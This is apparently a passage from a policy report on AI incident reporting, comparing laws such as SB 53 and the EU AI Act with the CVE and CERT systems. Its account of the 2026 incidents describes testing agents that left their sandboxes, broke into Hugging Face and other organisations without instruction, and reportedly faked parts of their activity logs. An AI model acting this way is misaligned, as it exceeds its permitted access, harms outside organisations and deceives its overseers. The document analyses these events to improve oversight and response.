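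Legal protection for companies that share information may also cover only some AI incidents. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they follow its rules for sharing "cyber threat indicators". The term covers methods of defeating security controls, so it would probably include details of an AI agent's break-in, but not obviously a chatbot's medical advice. The law is also a poor basis for a permanent arrangement, because Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then renewed it for only months at a time.

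### Voluntary reports and legal duties

All these bodies rely on voluntary reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a CSET paper, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It proposed requiring organisations to report certain incidents, letting them report others voluntarily, and letting members of the public and journalists report anything they saw. It also proposed an independent agency to investigate the causes of major incidents, as transport safety boards do.

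Several laws now impose part of the mandatory channel:

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | 1 January 2026 |
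| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
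| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in a company's product | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report 14 days after a fix is available | A national CSIRT and ENISA | 11 September 2026 |

The dates for Article 73 reflect the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Only the Cyber Resilience Act requires reports to go to CSIRTs, whose job is to respond. It covers AI products as it does other software, but a vulnerability must be reported only if there is evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. It is unclear whether an AI agent that attacks without being told to counts as a malicious actor.

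SB 53 is more specific to AI but less like a CERT. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The statute also includes a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Members of the public can report incidents too, according to the bill text that Sidley reproduces. CalMatters (2025) reported that the law also requires large developers to publish how they respond to such incidents and fines them up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks.

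The handling of reports after they are filed is weaker. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records laws and that Cal OES writes an anonymised summary once a year for the governor and legislature. The secrecy may make companies more candid, but another developer whose model has the same fault might not learn of it for up to a year, and then without enough detail to recognise it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* also lists a duty for developers to send summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries give the state some knowledge of unreleased models, but here too its role is to receive information.

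### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack those organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The companies' reports show fairly exactly who knew what.

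| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced a security alert to a test and advised that it need not stop |
| 6 July | OpenAI told JFrog, a software supplier, about a vulnerability its agents had exploited |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public that an AI agent had broken in; it did not know whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data |
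| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its own records and found three intrusions, the earliest from April |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified its testing partner and the three organisations, and reached two of them |
| 30 July | Anthropic told the public |

The ordinary security part of the response worked tolerably well. JFrog could repair its software, and one of the vulnerabilities later received a CVE ID. Hugging Face closed the holes, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens. But only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and to do that it had to realise that they were causing the incident.

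A coordinator could have helped most between 16 and 20 July. The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI's technical report describes how its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. If it had passed clues like this to a CERT that could circulate them privately among AI developers, OpenAI might have recognised its server days earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face was over by then, but the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the day OpenAI began shutting down the test.

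A CERT could also vouch for defenders before an emergency, so that the safety filters on AI models are less likely to block their work. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the filters blocked their requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines instead. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models (OpenAI, 2026).

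Anthropic's case is a stronger argument for passing warnings between developers. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the following day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had detected anything, although one intrusion had exposed several hundred rows of a company's production data. If OpenAI had privately warned Anthropic in June, when an alert first flagged the activity of OpenAI's agents, Anthropic might have started the same search weeks earlier.

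The companies also could not easily reach some people. By 30 July Anthropic was still trying to contact the third organisation. One of its models had put code online that ran on 15 outside systems, and Anthropic's report links only one of those systems to an organisation it notified. Anthropic told PyPI, the public software registry that had carried the code, and gave it information for identifying the attack. A CERT could have sent that information to other response teams, or published it so that the owners of the remaining systems could check their own machines.

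None of this would have helped before OpenAI understood its own alerts, because a coordinator can only pass on warnings it receives. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' activity in early July. It is now writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate, and on who decides whether to halt a test and notify outsiders. It found that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident.

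The law did not require a report either. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reports. The simplest reason is that nobody died or was injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is more debatable, because the statute excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, an outside review found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but the state would still have had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal proposal, has a broader exclusion. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the act would require reports only of events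 outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would not have covered this one even if the damage had been far greater.

KQED reports that OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the incident. OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. But they agreed to look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, although there had been irregular activity in May, and not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or responded. A CERT would not have filled these gaps either, because it depends on the company's cooperation. The investigation agency that Dixon and Frase propose comes closest to filling them.

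## How well have CVE and the CERTs worked?

There is decent evidence that publishing vulnerabilities makes suppliers fix them sooner, and security organisations around the world use CVE's names for them. It is much harder to tell whether CVE or the CERTs have reduced break-ins, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Their weaknesses are easier to document, and several have worsened since 2024.

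### Evidence of benefit

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested whether suppliers patch a flaw sooner once it is public. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, they estimated that disclosure raised the hazard rate of patching nearly two and a half times. The hazard rate is the probability that a supplier patches a flaw at a given moment if it has not already done so.

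For example, if a supplier had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any given day while a flaw was secret, it would take 69 days for half of such flaws to be patched. At 2.5 per cent a day, it would take about 27 days.

Suppliers also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed than to those it had not, which is the study's closest measure of a CERT's value. They patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source suppliers were faster than closed-source ones. A second public data set gave consistent results.

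The study did not choose at random which flaws were published, though, so publication and patching can have a common cause, such as attackers starting to use a flaw. CERT/CC turns away some minor cases, so suppliers may have been quicker to patch the flaws it handled because those flaws mattered more. The study measures when suppliers released patches, not how many users installed them or how many attackers learned of a flaw from the announcement. The effect also depends on the supplier being able to write a patch. Microsoft could patch EchoLeak, but it is doubtful that five companies could patch a jailbreak that works on all their models.

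The other evidence that CVE has worked is its wide adoption. By August 2026 it had more than 530 CNAs, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The European Union built its own vulnerability database around CVE IDs, and Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who heads ENISA's vulnerability services, said he did not expect another model to replace CVE. These organisations could have kept their own names for vulnerabilities, as the database companies did before 1999, so they presumably find the shared ones useful. But adoption does not show that CVE has made computers safer.

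### One government pays

CVE nearly stopped in April 2025. On 15 April, MITRE confirmed that federal funding for running the list would lapse the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported MITRE's statement that the website would stay up but add no new records after 16 April. Late on 15 April, CISA exercised an option in the contract (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025), so the service continued without a break.

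The extension was for 11 months. Members of the CVE Board announced a non-profit, later known as the CVE Foundation, that was ready to take over the list, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). A year later, in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026), Carvalho was still warning against a "single point of failure". He wanted trusted organisations to share the work while keeping one common set of IDs.

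The US government still funds CVE through CISA. CSO (2026) reported that the CVE Board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) cites sources who say that CVE has moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. These reports are reassuring, but they rest on unnamed sources and official statements, and a later budget could reverse the change.

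A law would make CISA's role in the CVE programme more secure. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write that role into the 2027 defence bill. But officials warned in August that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

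An AI registry with a single sponsor would have the same weakness as CVE, and while it was new it would have few users to defend it. The industry protested at once in 2025 because so many security products depend on CVE's names. AI companies could fund the registry instead, but they would then be paying for a list of their own flaws.

### The NVD backlog

A CVE Record often contains too little information for a company to decide what to patch first. NIST used to enrich every record in the NVD by adding severity scores, product names and weakness types, but it has had a large backlog since early 2024. CVE submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but could not clear the backlog.

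On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up trying to enrich everything. It now gives priority to three classes of vulnerability:

- those in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited
- those in software that the US federal government uses
- those in "critical software", which an executive order defines and which includes operating systems, web browsers and security tools.

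All other records still enter the NVD, but NIST does not schedule them for enrichment. It treated the backlog from before March 2026 the same way. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, and NIST will do it as resources allow. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one.

The categories of critical software that Help Net Security lists don't include AI. A vulnerability in a chatbot that no federal agency uses could therefore wait until attackers exploit it, unless somebody writes to NIST.

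The alternative is for CNAs to publish better records in the first place. CISA set out a plan for this in September 2026, as part of what it calls CVE's "Quality Era". *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical because the plan did not deal with the problem of software identifiers and CISA had not released its baseline figures. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the records are improving.

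CVE kept issuing IDs while enrichment stalled, which supports Mann and Christey's proposal for minimal entries. Keeping the name separate from the analysis would be harder in an AI registry, because developers need details such as the model's version to fix a flaw, and someone has to collect and check them. If one public office does this for every record, the registry is likely to develop a backlog too.

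### More reports than people can check

NIST made its decision before the steepest growth began. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts the CVE Records published each month:

| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 |

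There were 106,057 CVE records from January to November 2026, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025. November's count rose nearly sixfold from 2025 to 2026, which somewhat overstates the growth because November 2025 was unusually quiet, but October's count also quadrupled. At its record 2025 pace of about 3,500 records a month, NIST would have covered a fifth of the records from November 2026.

AI is probably the main cause of the recent jump. Epoch AI notes that the jump coincided with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 that can find vulnerabilities on its own. But growth had already sped up in October 2022, according to Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, and how CNAs assign IDs also affects the count. The Linux project, for example, became a CNA in 2024 and has since assigned IDs to thousands of bug fixes.

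The number of published CVE Records also understates the work of checking reported flaws. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in other organisations' software. Only 126 had led to published CVE Records when the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Somebody still has to check the others, many of which may be duplicates, false alarms or flaws still under embargo.

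More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's July 2026 forum on AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. They complained of duplicates and of reports with invented evidence, including citations of nonexistent files and functions. Companies received outside reports of flaws they had already found internally months earlier. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, said that automation had hardly reduced their manual work, and several participants mentioned burnout. The sample was self-selected and the organisers called their poll a beta test, so the results are better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common they are.

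Inaccurate reports remain a problem even though models have improved. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, the code-hosting company, told a conference in August that inaccurate reports had poured in during the first four months of the year. Most reports since then had been valid, Ficorilli said, but the bad ones had become more convincing. Checking one can take so long that a maintainer may find it easier to change the code anyway.

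CISA's vulnerability response team had 360 to 400 open cases at a time, clearly more than a year earlier. Gold Eagle, the new US clearinghouse, is meant to help with such work, but experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) consider the government's promises overblown.

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the forum that none of this is a catastrophe. CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, and a longer list can mean that more organisations are looking for flaws and documenting them. Only a small fraction of vulnerabilities ever need urgent action. He would judge the system by the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit and the number that suppliers fix, not by the total listed.

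VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 support him. Compared with the previous six months, published CVEs grew by 45 per cent and known exploited vulnerabilities by 10 per cent, The Next Web (2026) reports. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. These figures are already out of date, because CNAs published twice as many records in the five months after June as in the first half of the year. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) projected 65,632 records for the whole year, a total that the CVE list passed in September.

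Katie Noble, a CVE Board member who leads product security response at Intel, disagrees. She said in August that the programme was not designed for such an influx and that she did not think it could keep up. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, also on the Board, thought a competitor could replace CVE if it failed to adapt.

Gamblin is right about naming, at least so far. CNAs published more than 17,000 records in November, which would have been impossible if the numbering had broken down. Noble has the better case about the rest of the process. People still have to validate each report, find the responsible supplier and write the fix, and forum participants described delays at each of these stages.

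A registry of AI flaws would probably run into the same problem sooner. A model can generate thousands of variants of a jailbreak in an afternoon, and the target may respond differently each time someone tests one. Software maintainers can at least look for a faulty line of code to see whether two reports describe the same flaw.

### Letting AI companies assign IDs

The CVE Program's main experiment in handling the volume brings in the companies whose models are producing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have temporary CNA status for vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software. OpenAI was already a CNA for its own products, so the new role covers flaws in other people's products.

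The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and a human check of each finding. The company must look for duplicates, tell the supplier before the public and, where feasible, propose a fix. It should not assign an ID to a flaw that attackers could reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. Who names the flaw depends on the supplier:

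1. If the supplier is a CNA, or another CNA is listed as covering it, the AI company must not assign an ID.
2. If the product's security policy names some other CNA, the AI company must work with that one, unless restrictive terms make it impossible.
3. Any other supplier may choose a CNA. If no CNA has assigned an ID after 72 hours, the AI company can assign one and publish the record itself.

Disputes over scope go to the Root. The third rule prevents a supplier that doesn't respond from blocking a record, but 72 hours is short for a volunteer maintainer who checks the project only at weekends. The AI company can then both find the flaw and judge whether it is real, and it has an interest in showing what its model can do. The human check limits this problem less than an outside check would, because the company provides the reviewer.

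Validation is also slow, and Anthropic skips it for some projects. In October 2026 it began sending unreviewed, model-generated reports to open-source maintainers who opt in, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). This need not break the pilot's rules, which apply to assigning IDs, but it leaves the maintainers to check the reports.

The pilot runs for six months. The programme will then review its results, risks and burden, and may extend, change or end it. No results seem to be public yet. In August the CVE Board reaffirmed that the pilot operates within the existing rules and asked a small group to look at scope, duplicates and credit for discoveries.

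If an AI registry copied this arrangement, the conflicts would be more serious, because a few companies build both the leading models and the best tools for testing them, and they would often be reporting on direct competitors. Deferring to the supplier would protect it from unfair reports but would also let it withhold fair ones.

### Suppliers as judges of their own products

A supplier that assigns CVE IDs for its own products has some reason to reject reports, since a record can embarrass it and commit it to fixing the flaw. But the Linux kernel project has published far more records than most suppliers would, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak a higher severity score than NVD did.

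Still, a supplier can keep its record small by writing a narrow policy. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks and covers only vulnerabilities discovered outside the company's standard internal security processes. There are sensible reasons for the second limit, since companies fix many bugs before anyone is at risk. But as AI tools find more flaws internally, a list that omits them will become a poorer guide to how often a product has failed.

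CVE's main safeguard is that someone else can overrule the supplier, through a Root once the flaw is public and through the dispute procedure before that. But the researcher must know about these routes and persist, and the people who hear the case may need the supplier's help to decide it. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that CNAs of last resort depend on suppliers for expertise about the product, and that overloaded suppliers may not answer in time.

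NIST's triage has weakened another check, its separate severity scores. These gave users a second opinion on a supplier's own rating, but users now have to request them.

Outsiders would depend more on the supplier to confirm flaws in AI systems. They can take apart a copy of file server software and show where it fails. With a hosted model, the company holds the weights and logs and can change the system before anyone repeats the test. An appeal body for AI flaws would need its own access to the system, or it would have to rely on the company's account.

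### The Tor dispute

CERTs depend on people trusting them with secrets, and CERT/CC's home institution damaged that trust in 2014. Two researchers from Carnegie Mellon's CERT were due to speak at the Black Hat security conference about identifying users of Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from. The organisers cancelled the talk because the university had not approved the material for release. The Tor Project, which maintains Tor, then announced that someone had attacked the live network for five months.

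In November 2015 the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying the university at least $1 million for the attack. The FBI called the accusation inaccurate. The university said it complied with lawful subpoenas and received no funding for doing so. In February 2016 a federal judge in Seattle confirmed that the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC, had identified a defendant's internet address during research funded by the Defense Department, and that investigators had obtained the address by subpoena. The defendant was an alleged administrator of the drug market Silk Road 2.0.

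So the university may have had little choice but to hand over the data once it had collected them. The avoidable mistake was letting one institution both collect identifying data on a live network and ask the public to trust it with undisclosed flaws. It is hard to know how many researchers, if any, stopped reporting to CERT/CC as a result.

An AI response team would hold even more sensitive material, such as users' conversations with a chatbot or the details of an unreleased model, and courts could demand it too. The form that Longpre and colleagues built avoids this by keeping no copy of any report. A team that has to connect reports from several companies needs to keep copies, so it would have to decide in advance which data to refuse and how soon to delete the rest.
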